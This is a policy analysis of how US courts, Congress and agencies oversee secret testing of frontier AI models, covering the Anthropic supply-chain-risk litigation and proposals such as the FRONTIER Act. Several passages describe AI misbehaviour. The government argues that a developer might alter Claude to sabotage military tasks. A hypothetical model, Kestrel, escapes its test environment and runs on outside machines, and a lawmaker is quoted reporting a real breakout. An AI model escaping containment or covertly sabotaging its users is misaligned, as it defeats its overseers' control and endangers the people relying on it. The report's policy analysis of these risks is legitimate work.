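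The court ruled against TikTok relying only on evidence the company could answer, and it did not decide whether it could have used the classified material. It also deferred heavily to the government's prediction that China might exploit Americans' data, although TikTok's lawyers called the danger speculative.

A judge sometimes has to consider classified evidence. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reviewed the Defense Department's listing of the drone maker DJI as a "Chinese military company". It held that the lower court "erred by relying only on the unclassified record" on one issue, according to a Reuters report quoted by Chu (2026) in *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI’s Pentagon listing*. DJI lost its due-process claim and stayed on the list, as McNabb (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*.

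Four days later Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, won its due-process claim over the same list because the Defense Department had not warned it, shown it the unclassified evidence or let it respond before listing it. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote both opinions. The court sent the case back but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The most important recent cases concern Anthropic, an American developer. Its contracts barred the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

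On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in the D.C. Circuit and challenged the other in a federal court in California.

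The government argued that Anthropic might build hidden restrictions into Claude that would endanger troops. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its opinions. Its lawyer also told the D.C. Circuit that the department could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
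|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Did Anthropic pose such a risk? | No, because it had openly refused a contract term | Yes, because it might alter Claude to block military tasks |
| Did it get a fair chance to respond? | No, because notice should have come first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
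| Why did the department act? | To retaliate for Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims on August 27 | The government won, two to one, on September 25 |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memo. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, who would have had less of a stake in the negotiations.

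Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides whether to install it. She also pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic on March 4, two days after the date of his memo, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

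Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but she thought deference could not make up for the missing evidence. The case shows how useful an open record can be. The government filed all of its evidence publicly, so Anthropic could show that the main concern in the memo was based on a technical misunderstanding.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas put more weight on the department's uncertainty. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute had also arisen during a military operation over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in it. Katsas concluded that the department had "ample support" for its decision. Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented.

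The D.C. Circuit was applying a broader law, which also lets officials delay notice when a security need is urgent, and this explains some of the difference between the rulings. But both laws target sabotage and similar tampering, and the judges disagreed about how much evidence the department needed before it could act on a fear of tampering. Lin's approach is more convincing here, because an official can distrust almost any company that refuses a demand.

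In April the D.C. Circuit had already declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict. A developer may therefore remain under a restriction for months before a court rules.

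Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements suggested it had different threats in mind.

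As of November 20, the full court had not said whether it would take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. In April, the government appealed Lin's earlier, temporary order in the California case, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

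For now, the D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling covers the wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

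Both laws concern what the government buys. Courts give agencies a lot of freedom to choose their suppliers, so the D.C. ruling doesn't show that judges would defer as much if officials stopped a developer from selling a model to the public.

### Why Executive Order 14409 offers little to sue over

A developer would struggle to challenge the NSA director's decision to label its model a "covered frontier model". Courts normally review only final decisions that have legal consequences, but the scheme is voluntary and the label carries no penalty of its own. The threshold is secret, so the developer also can't easily show that the director misapplied it.

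However, the order's clause denying anyone a right to sue can't override the Constitution. If the director labelled a model because its developer had criticised the president, the developer could claim retaliation, as Anthropic did in California.

A developer would have a stronger case if another department attached a penalty to the label. Hesai won partly because its listing damaged its reputation and automatically disqualified it from some government contracts. If the Defense Department refused to buy covered models from companies that skipped the NSA's review, a court might well require notice and a chance to respond.

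Informal pressure is harder to challenge in court. Lin treated Hegseth's social media post as a final decision because it gave contractors orders that took effect immediately. A private request to delay a model is harder to treat that way, especially if the developer agrees to it. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a court would probably question whether there was any order to cancel.

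Members of the public have even less chance of success in court. If the NSA failed to label a dangerous model and hackers used it to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to show that the missing label caused the attack. That would be difficult because a label doesn't keep a model off the market. Even if the hospital could show this, a court can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific step, and no statute requires the NSA to test or label any model.

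Congress could change this by requiring the NSA by law to assess certain models by a deadline and give written reasons. The law would also need to specify who could sue and in which court. Without such a law, lawsuits can do little about an agency that misses a danger.

### Ways to test secret evidence

Judges could more easily catch mistakes in classified evidence if someone other than the government's lawyers could see and challenge it. One option is to show it to a company lawyer with a security clearance. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, ruled on the Treasury's decision to freeze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon. It held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or letting a cleared lawyer see it. But the court let the charity's designation stand because it thought neither step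 would have changed the result.

In an AI case, the company would also need an engineer with a security clearance. A lawyer could notice a contradiction in an NSA report, but probably not that the testers had given a model the wrong tools. The government may reasonably object to showing its hacking test to a developer's employee, who could help train the next model to pass it. An outside expert who had promised not to work for any developer for a few years would be a safer choice.

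Britain and Canada use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers appointed to represent the interests of someone who can't see the evidence. British courts first used them in immigration cases, and Parliament extended the system to civil cases generally in 2013. Once special advocates have read the secret material, they normally can't discuss it with the person they represent unless the court permits it, so they may never learn about an innocent explanation that the person could easily have given.

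The special-advocate system has had some successes. In 2004 English judges upheld the release of a Libyan detainee known as M, and the Lord Chief Justice cited the case as evidence that special advocates could help people get justice. In 2009 a Canadian judge threw out the government's security case against a Syrian man, Hassan Almrei, after special advocates had challenged the secret evidence. Yet in 2011 most of Britain's special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. Their view deserves particular weight because they had seen the evidence and knew what they had been unable to ask.

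Requiring an unclassified summary reduces this problem. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough of the case against them to instruct their special advocates. Two years later it declined to apply the same minimum to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A company in a dispute over an AI model might not be told that much in Britain either. Canadian law requires the judge in an immigration security case to ensure the person receives a summary.

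A summary of a model test would be relatively easy to write. The NSA could tell a developer that its model had broken into 14 of 20 industrial control systems, how long it had taken and what tools it had used, without identifying the systems. The developer could repeat the test on similar equipment and tell the court if it got a very different result. A special advocate with technical help could check that the summary was accurate.

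These procedures would need to be much faster than an ordinary lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case but still took more than six months, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. A court could hold a first hearing within days and decide only whether the restriction should continue while the two sides prepared. The government would then have to keep a list of lawyers and experts who already had security clearances.

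## What legislatures and auditors can see

Unlike a court, which can act only when somebody sues, Congress can question an agency at any time, and it can cut the agency's budget or rewrite its powers. But legislators do most of this in public, and the NSA keeps most of what it knows about AI models secret.

### What secrecy does to each tool

Congress's strongest tool is its control over spending. The civilian testing centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and anyone can look up that figure and argue that it's too low. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The public can't debate the NSA's testing budget in the same way, because the government publishes only totals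 for intelligence spending. Members of Congress can read the details in a classified document but can't quote them in a debate.

Senators can question nominees to head the NSA and NIST before voting on whether to confirm them. The testing centre's director doesn't need Senate confirmation, so senators had no vote on either of the directors who left in 2026. A nominee to run the NSA can save any answer about secret tests for a closed session, where voters can't judge it.

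Congress can pass laws that require regular reports. A December 2025 law on American investment in sensitive foreign technology requires a yearly unclassified report, which may have a classified annex. The Treasury and Commerce Secretaries must also testify every year for five years, according to the U.S. Code. If the chair and the senior minority member of a responsible committee jointly ask about a technology, the Treasury Secretary must decide whether it may be an acute threat and explain the decision. Legislators have no similar right to an explanation of decisions under the testing scheme in Executive Order 14409, because no statute governs it.

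Officials can share secrets in closed briefings. In October 2026 the senior Democrats on two House committees questioned President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. They asked for a closed briefing on matters such as document retention, vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards, as reported in FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). But members of Congress often can't do much with what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules forbade. A briefing on an AI hacking test would leave many members in the same position.

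Inspectors general audit departments from the inside and report to Congress. The Defense Secretary can stop the Defense Department's inspector general from examining intelligence or military plans if national security requires it, but Congress must then receive an explanation. Each inspector general covers only one department, so an auditor at Commerce who traced a bad test result to the NSA would need help from the Defense Department. President Trump weakened the inspectors' independence in January 2025 by dismissing about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued.

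The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and some of its auditors hold security clearances. Its 2017 audit of the pathogen programme led to changes in who inspects which laboratory. GAO has less power over intelligence agencies. It can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

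### Committees that each see one part

Congress divides oversight by subject, so several committees share responsibility for a hybrid design.

| Agency | Main Senate committees | Main House committees |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and NIST | Commerce | Science |
| NSA | Armed Services; Intelligence | Armed Services; Intelligence |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| Treasury, on foreign investment | Banking | Financial Services |
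| Commerce, on export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |

Some members of Congress sit on both civilian and national-security committees, but Congress does little to ensure this overlap. The Senate reserves seats on its Intelligence Committee for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary Committees, but none for the Commerce Committee. The House has a similar rule that leaves out the Science Committee. The legislators who know most about the civilian centre may therefore have no colleague who can read the NSA's results. Reserving one seat for each of the omitted committees would be an easy improvement.

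The president's Super Intelligence Force is even harder to follow, because each of its four leaders answers to different committees. They come from an intelligence office, the Defense Department, a consumer-protection agency and the federal personnel office. The group adopted its charter on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so its 120 days probably end on February 12, 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system for AI companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. If the reports stay in the Defense Department, the Commerce and Science Committees may struggle to get them.

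### One committee that saw everything

From 1946 to 1977, Congress gave a single committee sole charge of legislation on both civilian and military nuclear matters. This was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Defense Department for its nuclear work. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the joint committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

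The joint committee learned about decisions early enough to change them. From 1951, the AEC had to put any plan to share secret atomic data with another country before the committee for 30 days, which gave members a chance to object. (The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't veto executive decisions in this way.) Senators on the committee also used confirmation hearings to influence the AEC, and approved John McCone as its head only after he promised to run it much as they wanted.

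Senator Stuart Symington's experience is the best evidence for having a single committee. He served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1971.

But Symington was also shocked by how close the committee was to the officials it oversaw, especially Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine programme. In 1960 another member, Representative Craig Hosmer, had complained that it was unclear which policies the committee set and which the AEC set. Nearly all the members wanted more nuclear power. Because they controlled the secret information, few others in Congress could tell them they were wrong.

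Even though the joint committee had a right to information, the AEC withheld information from it in the early 1970s about failed tests of emergency cooling. By then the public was worried about reactor safety, and in 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it the next year and gave its role to the committees with jurisdiction over each subject, according to *42 USC 2258*.

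In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested a similar joint committee for intelligence, but Congress did not create one. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the existing intelligence committees already had the same right to be "fully and currently informed", so a lack of formal access could not explain their weakness. The NSA could also argue that testing a company's AI model isn't an intelligence activity and so falls outside the duty to keep those committees informed.

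The research service also suggested a milder option, in which separate committees meet jointly for particular tasks, such as budget hearings. This would suit AI better than a new joint committee. The Senate Commerce and Intelligence Committees could hold a closed hearing each year to compare the civilian centre's results with the NSA's. Members would see both sets of results without a small group controlling them.

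### What CFIUS tells Congress

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has unusually formal duties to Congress. Amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* show that until 2018, the senior officials who certified a cleared deal had to identify the factors that decided the case. They now only have to certify that all the relevant factors received full consideration. Congress learns much less from this, because officials could use the same wording for every deal.

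The law also requires CFIUS to give Congress an annual report listing cases, with basic information about the companies and the outcome of each. If it recommended that the president block a deal, the classified version must say so, and members can ask for a classified briefing.

The public version gives totals, time taken, industries, countries and the kinds of conditions CFIUS imposed. It leaves out the companies' names, the intelligence about particular buyers and any disagreement among the departments. CFIUS must normally keep even the existence of a filing confidential. This encourages companies to file voluntarily, but readers who learn that 25 notices led to mitigation or conditions in 2025 can't judge whether any of those conditions made sense.

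Congress usually receives the certification after CFIUS has cleared the deal, when the government can reopen it only in special circumstances. The reports are therefore more useful for improving the system than for correcting a particular decision. For example, the text of a 2018 law, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, cites GAO's figures on CFIUS's staff shortage and gives the committee special hiring powers.

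### Questions about AI testing in 2026

In 2026, legislators from both parties questioned the administration about AI testing, mostly by letter. It was hard to tell who should receive the letters. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the halt to the civilian centre's reports and sent copies to the NSA's director, three cabinet secretaries and the White House chief of staff (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

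In a letter on August 3 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), five Democratic senators asked six officials how the government decides that a model is too dangerous, which agencies are responsible, what legal powers they are using and how a company can appeal. The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five, Senate Intelligence Committee vice chair Mark Warner, may have already known some of the answers and wanted them made public. If he didn't know them, even a senator with wide access to classified information couldn't tell who was making the decisions.

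Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary why officials had blocked the centre's reports and removed its leaders. Khanna had found a contradiction in public documents. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, but the centre had reportedly dropped this subject from its latest evaluations. Khanna also asked whether the centre would test for propaganda in future.

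Neither August letter appears to have received a public answer. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers when they wrote, so they couldn't issue subpoenas on their own. This will change in the House in January, after the Democrats' midterm victory. Zoe Lofgren is expected to lead the Science Committee, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). She has said she would have supported a $100 million budget for the centre. Her committee could demand the Commerce Department's records, but it would have more trouble getting the NSA's.

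The letters from Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds came closer to covering both the civilian and national-security sides of government. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel. On October 13 they wrote to Kratsios and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They asked the administration to give CAISSI enough money and technical expertise, and to ensure that CAISSI, the Energy Department and its laboratories could test models independently. They also wanted qualified outside testers to supplement the government's work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

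On November 17 the senators wrote to Clayton again, mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They asked for a plan that assigned responsibilities to agencies, set measurable milestones and specified the money and legal powers required. The second letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), names NIST, CISA and the national laboratories but not the NSA, and it sets no deadline for a reply. The senators were mostly urging the administration to do more, which is useful, but they did not ask to see any test results. Their partnership would be a stronger check if they used it to compare what their two committees know.

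### How Britain divides the work

The British Parliament divides oversight in a similar way. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee oversees the department that contains the AI Security Institute. That committee can question ministers in public but has no routine access to secret intelligence. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members drawn from both Houses, oversees the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre.

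Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can read highly classified material, but the government has a good deal of control over them. The prime minister nominates the members, ministers can withhold sensitive information, and the prime minister can remove passages from a report before publication. In October 2019 the committee gave Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in Britain. The public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

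Secret work in a civilian department can go without full oversight from either committee. When Parliament created a new system for reviewing foreign investment in 2021, the House of Lords wanted the Intelligence and Security Committee to receive secret reports on it. The government refused and left oversight to the committee that covered the business department. The AI Security Institute has the same problem because it works with intelligence agencies but belongs to a civilian ministry.

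### Evidence that oversight works

The Intelligence and Security Committee has shown that legislators can improve secret technical work. In 2013 it examined a laboratory that checked equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, for security flaws. Huawei paid for the laboratory and employed its staff. The committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. The government did not do this, but it gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments and set up an oversight board.

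Political pressure can change a decision without showing that it was wrong. In 2006, after CFIUS had approved a Dubai company's purchase of American port terminals, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block it, and the company agreed to sell the terminals. Many members had objected before they saw the evidence, so we can learn little from the case about whether legislators can judge secret work.

A legislator can also find an error and be unable to correct it. In March 2013 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told Senator Ron Wyden in a public hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false but couldn't say so publicly. The public learned the truth three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks, and in 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.

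By these standards, Congress's oversight of AI testing achieved little in 2026. The civilian centre published assessments of two Chinese models in July, after Budd's letter, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted them. In November ABC News was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did better on AI chips when it published confidential export-licence figures, so outsiders could see how many chips the Commerce Department had approved for China.

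GAO could provide a more direct test. Its cleared auditors could compare CAISI's and the NSA's results for several models that both had examined, and ask the agencies to explain any large differences. The relevant committees would get the full report, and the public would get a version without the test questions. If GAO found a serious error and the agencies corrected it, that would be good evidence that Congress can supervise secret testing. If the NSA refused the auditors access, Congress would at least know that it needed to change the law.

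## How each design would handle one frontier AI model

This section uses an invented case to compare the seven designs. Brindle, a large American developer, wants to release a model called Kestrel in 30 days. Civilian testers try to get Kestrel to help with cyberattacks and find its safeguards adequate. But the NSA has intercepted messages in which a foreign intelligence service describes a way around those safeguards and a plan to use Kestrel against American water utilities. The NSA wants to delay the release until day 90 so that the utilities can repair their software. It can't show Brindle the messages without revealing that it reads the service's messages. Brindle is told only that the concern involves utilities, and it replies that rival models already on sale are just as good at hacking.

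We describe the civilian testing centre and the NSA's scheme as they work now. For the other designs, we assume that Congress has copied the older procedure, including its time limits, for AI. We count days from when officials accept Brindle's application or get access to the model.

The last four rows cover proposals from Congress: the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026); the draft it came from, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*; Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*; and a 2024 framework by Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues.

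| Design or proposal | Who tests | Who decides | By when | What officials or the developer publish | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing centre | CAISSI, with the NSA for secret tests | Brindle | Day 30, Brindle's own date | CAISSI's findings, if officials allow it | Nobody, as there is no order |
| Security decider | The NSA | The NSA on the label, Brindle on release | Up to 30 days of government access | Nothing required | Probably nobody |
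| Separate regulator | Its own staff and borrowed experts | Its members, by majority | No fixed limit | The decision and unclassified reasons | Brindle, in court |
| Joint committee | Member departments | The committee or the president | Day 120 at the latest | Yearly totals and any presidential order | Brindle, on constitutional grounds |
| Licence with security advice | The commission, with security reviewers | The commission | Advice by day 127 to 238 | The decision, reasons and unclassified advice | Brindle, in court |
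| Division by function | Nobody tests the model | A science agency on the site and staff, after FBI checks | No fixed limit | Yearly totals | A person refused access |
| Commerce-led control | Commerce, through CAISSI | Commerce, then senior officials, then the president | Day 53 for a first ruling, day 90 to reach the president | Usually nothing | Defense, State or Energy; Brindle has little recourse |
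| FRONTIER Act | Brindle and a licensed private assessor | The Commerce Secretary | At any time | Brindle's report and final orders | Brindle, at a hearing and then in court |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI and licensed private auditors | Brindle | Day 30 | Brindle's report and combined audit findings | Nobody, as there is no order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Brindle, once it has taken part | Before release | Yearly advice to Congress | Ordinary court review |
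| Romney framework | The chosen regulator | The chosen regulator | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator |

### What happens on day 30

Under the testing centre or the NSA's scheme, Kestrel goes on sale on day 30 unless Brindle changes its mind. CAISSI can pass on a warning and the NSA's director can label the model, but neither can order a delay. Officials who were alarmed enough could turn to export controls, as they did with Anthropic's models in June, but those would be a much cruder restriction than the NSA wanted.

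Brindle's schedule also creates a problem for the NSA's scheme, because the government can have the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. If the NSA uses all 30 days, the water utilities receive Kestrel on the same day as the foreign service. A ten-day review would give the utilities a 20-day head start, which is probably more useful than extra testing because the NSA already knows about the planned attack.

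Where the law requires approval, the NSA could get its delay even if its argument failed. In a committee like CFIUS, the Defense Department alone could force an investigation that might run until day 90, and the telecommunications procedure would probably take longer. Brindle might lose three months despite having a good answer to the NSA, so Congress could not copy these time limits unchanged for AI.

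### Getting the secret to the people who decide

With shorter deadlines, much would depend on whether the people deciding could read the intercepted messages. Members of a separate regulator could read them if they held clearances and had the same right to information as members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They would still need staff who could judge whether the foreign service's method would work.

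The joint committee has an advantage here because the NSA's concern is narrow enough that another member might suggest a condition to address it. For example, Brindle could release Kestrel on time but block it from working on industrial-control software for 60 days, except for customers Brindle has vetted.

Under Commerce-led control, the Commerce official serving as chair could approve the release over the Defense Department's objection. Defense could appeal, but it might not persuade the other departments if only the NSA fully understood the danger.

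A commission that takes security advice would probably follow the NSA's. It would at least have to answer Brindle's point about rival models, because a court could overturn a decision that ignored it.

In the laboratory design, the messages would matter only if they cast suspicion on someone who worked at Brindle, and nobody would ask whether the model itself is dangerous.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, also in Commerce, but would not have to follow the advice. No security agency would have a role in this emergency power, so the NSA would have to persuade the Secretary informally.

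Suppose it succeeds, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 29. Brindle has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The order lapses by day 74. To hold Kestrel back until day 90, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, which requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Brindle could ask a court to review the evidence only after the final order.

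The hearing would cause trouble in this case because the Secretary must give Brindle "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. The Secretary could avoid relying on the messages by having CAISSI reproduce the foreign service's method in an unclassified test. That would also be fairer to Brindle, but it would fail if the messages did not describe the method in enough detail. A rule requiring an unclassified summary would be better than leaving the Secretary to choose between disclosure and inaction.

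Brindle's defence might also fail because of the bill's wording. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. Brindle could still argue that help sold by a rival is "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses but doesn't define.

The commerce and judiciary committees in Congress would receive each order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The orders would not go to the intelligence committees, whose members are more used to judging intercepted messages.

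The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use an export control for that purpose. They might still use one for a different reason, such as keeping American technology from a rival.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

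### The other proposals

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft gave security agencies a larger role but gave nobody an emergency power like the Secretary's. CAISI would have developed its evaluation methods in consultation with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies. A private auditor who found that a developer's breach of the rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have had seven days to tell the Attorney General, who could then have sued. If Brindle followed the rules, the Attorney General could not have sued it under them.

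When the draft appeared in June, a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats disliked its limits on state laws and Republicans feared that regulation would harm innovation. The draft remained a discussion draft, and its sponsors turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act. The draft's duty to consult security agencies is now in Obernolte's separate bill on the testing centre, H.R. 9363, so Congress would have to pass both bills to get the consultation and the emergency power.

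Hawley and Blumenthal's programme in the Energy Department would offer "standardized and classified testing", according to the entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of the largest models would have to submit them before release. The department could therefore test Kestrel against the method in the messages without telling Brindle where the method came from.

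But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no actual power to regulate developers and no new money. The *Review* calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and penalties a "de facto regulatory scheme". Brindle could apparently release Kestrel after a bad result, as long as it had taken part. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and had not advanced by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

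Romney's framework would have required a licence before release. It left open whether the regulator should be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee modeled on CFIUS. The NSA's influence over Kestrel would have depended on that choice, because the Defense Department might have had a vote on the committee but not necessarily under the other three options. The framework was never a bill, and the Senate bill that followed it, which named Commerce as the regulator, has lapsed.

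### If the model escapes and there is no enemy

Now suppose that no foreign service is involved, but during an internal test Kestrel breaks out of its isolated computer and starts running on machines that Brindle doesn't control. Something similar may already have happened. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced American system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

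The case for letting the NSA decide is much weaker here. Its staff could help explain how Kestrel got out, but the threshold in Executive Order 14409 measures how well a model hacks, not whether it tries to escape. A close copy of CFIUS would also be a poor fit, since its analysis starts with a foreign buyer's intentions. Export control would fit poorly too, because a model that Brindle runs only on its own American computers may never be exported. Under any design where review starts only with an application to release a model, the review could come months too late.

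The laboratory design was nearly useless in the original case but does much better here, because its inspectors check containment and laboratories must report even small escapes. A separate regulator could also set containment rules if Congress let it license the training and internal use of models, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the operation of reactors.

The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use. Brindle would have to report the loss of control within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the earlier draft, and the Secretary could suspend further work on Kestrel. But an escape would justify an emergency order only if it threatened a disaster on the scale the bill requires. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containment after an incident involving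 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists loss of control among the incidents its tests should cover, according to Congress Docket. Romney's framework dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, so it would not have applied to an escape that involved none of them.

### If the weights are already public

In the last version, Brindle posted Kestrel's weights online a week ago, and thousands of people have copies, including the foreign service. A delay would no longer protect anyone, and inspecting Brindle's storage would be pointless. The separate regulator, the joint committee, the licensing commission and the Commerce Department might still punish Brindle or stop it from offering an improved version, but they could not retrieve the copies. The NSA's framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

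The FRONTIER Act has the same limit. An emergency order would bind Brindle, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded Kestrel and was using it independently. The bill treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, which requires the developer to publish a new report but not to wait for permission. Under Romney's framework, a regulator could have licensed Kestrel for vetted customers while refusing an open release.

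CAISSI would lose the least, because its work does not depend on stopping a release. It could download Kestrel, test it without Brindle's consent and publish a warning, as it did in July with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The NSA could help by telling CISA which utility systems to repair first, without explaining how it knew.
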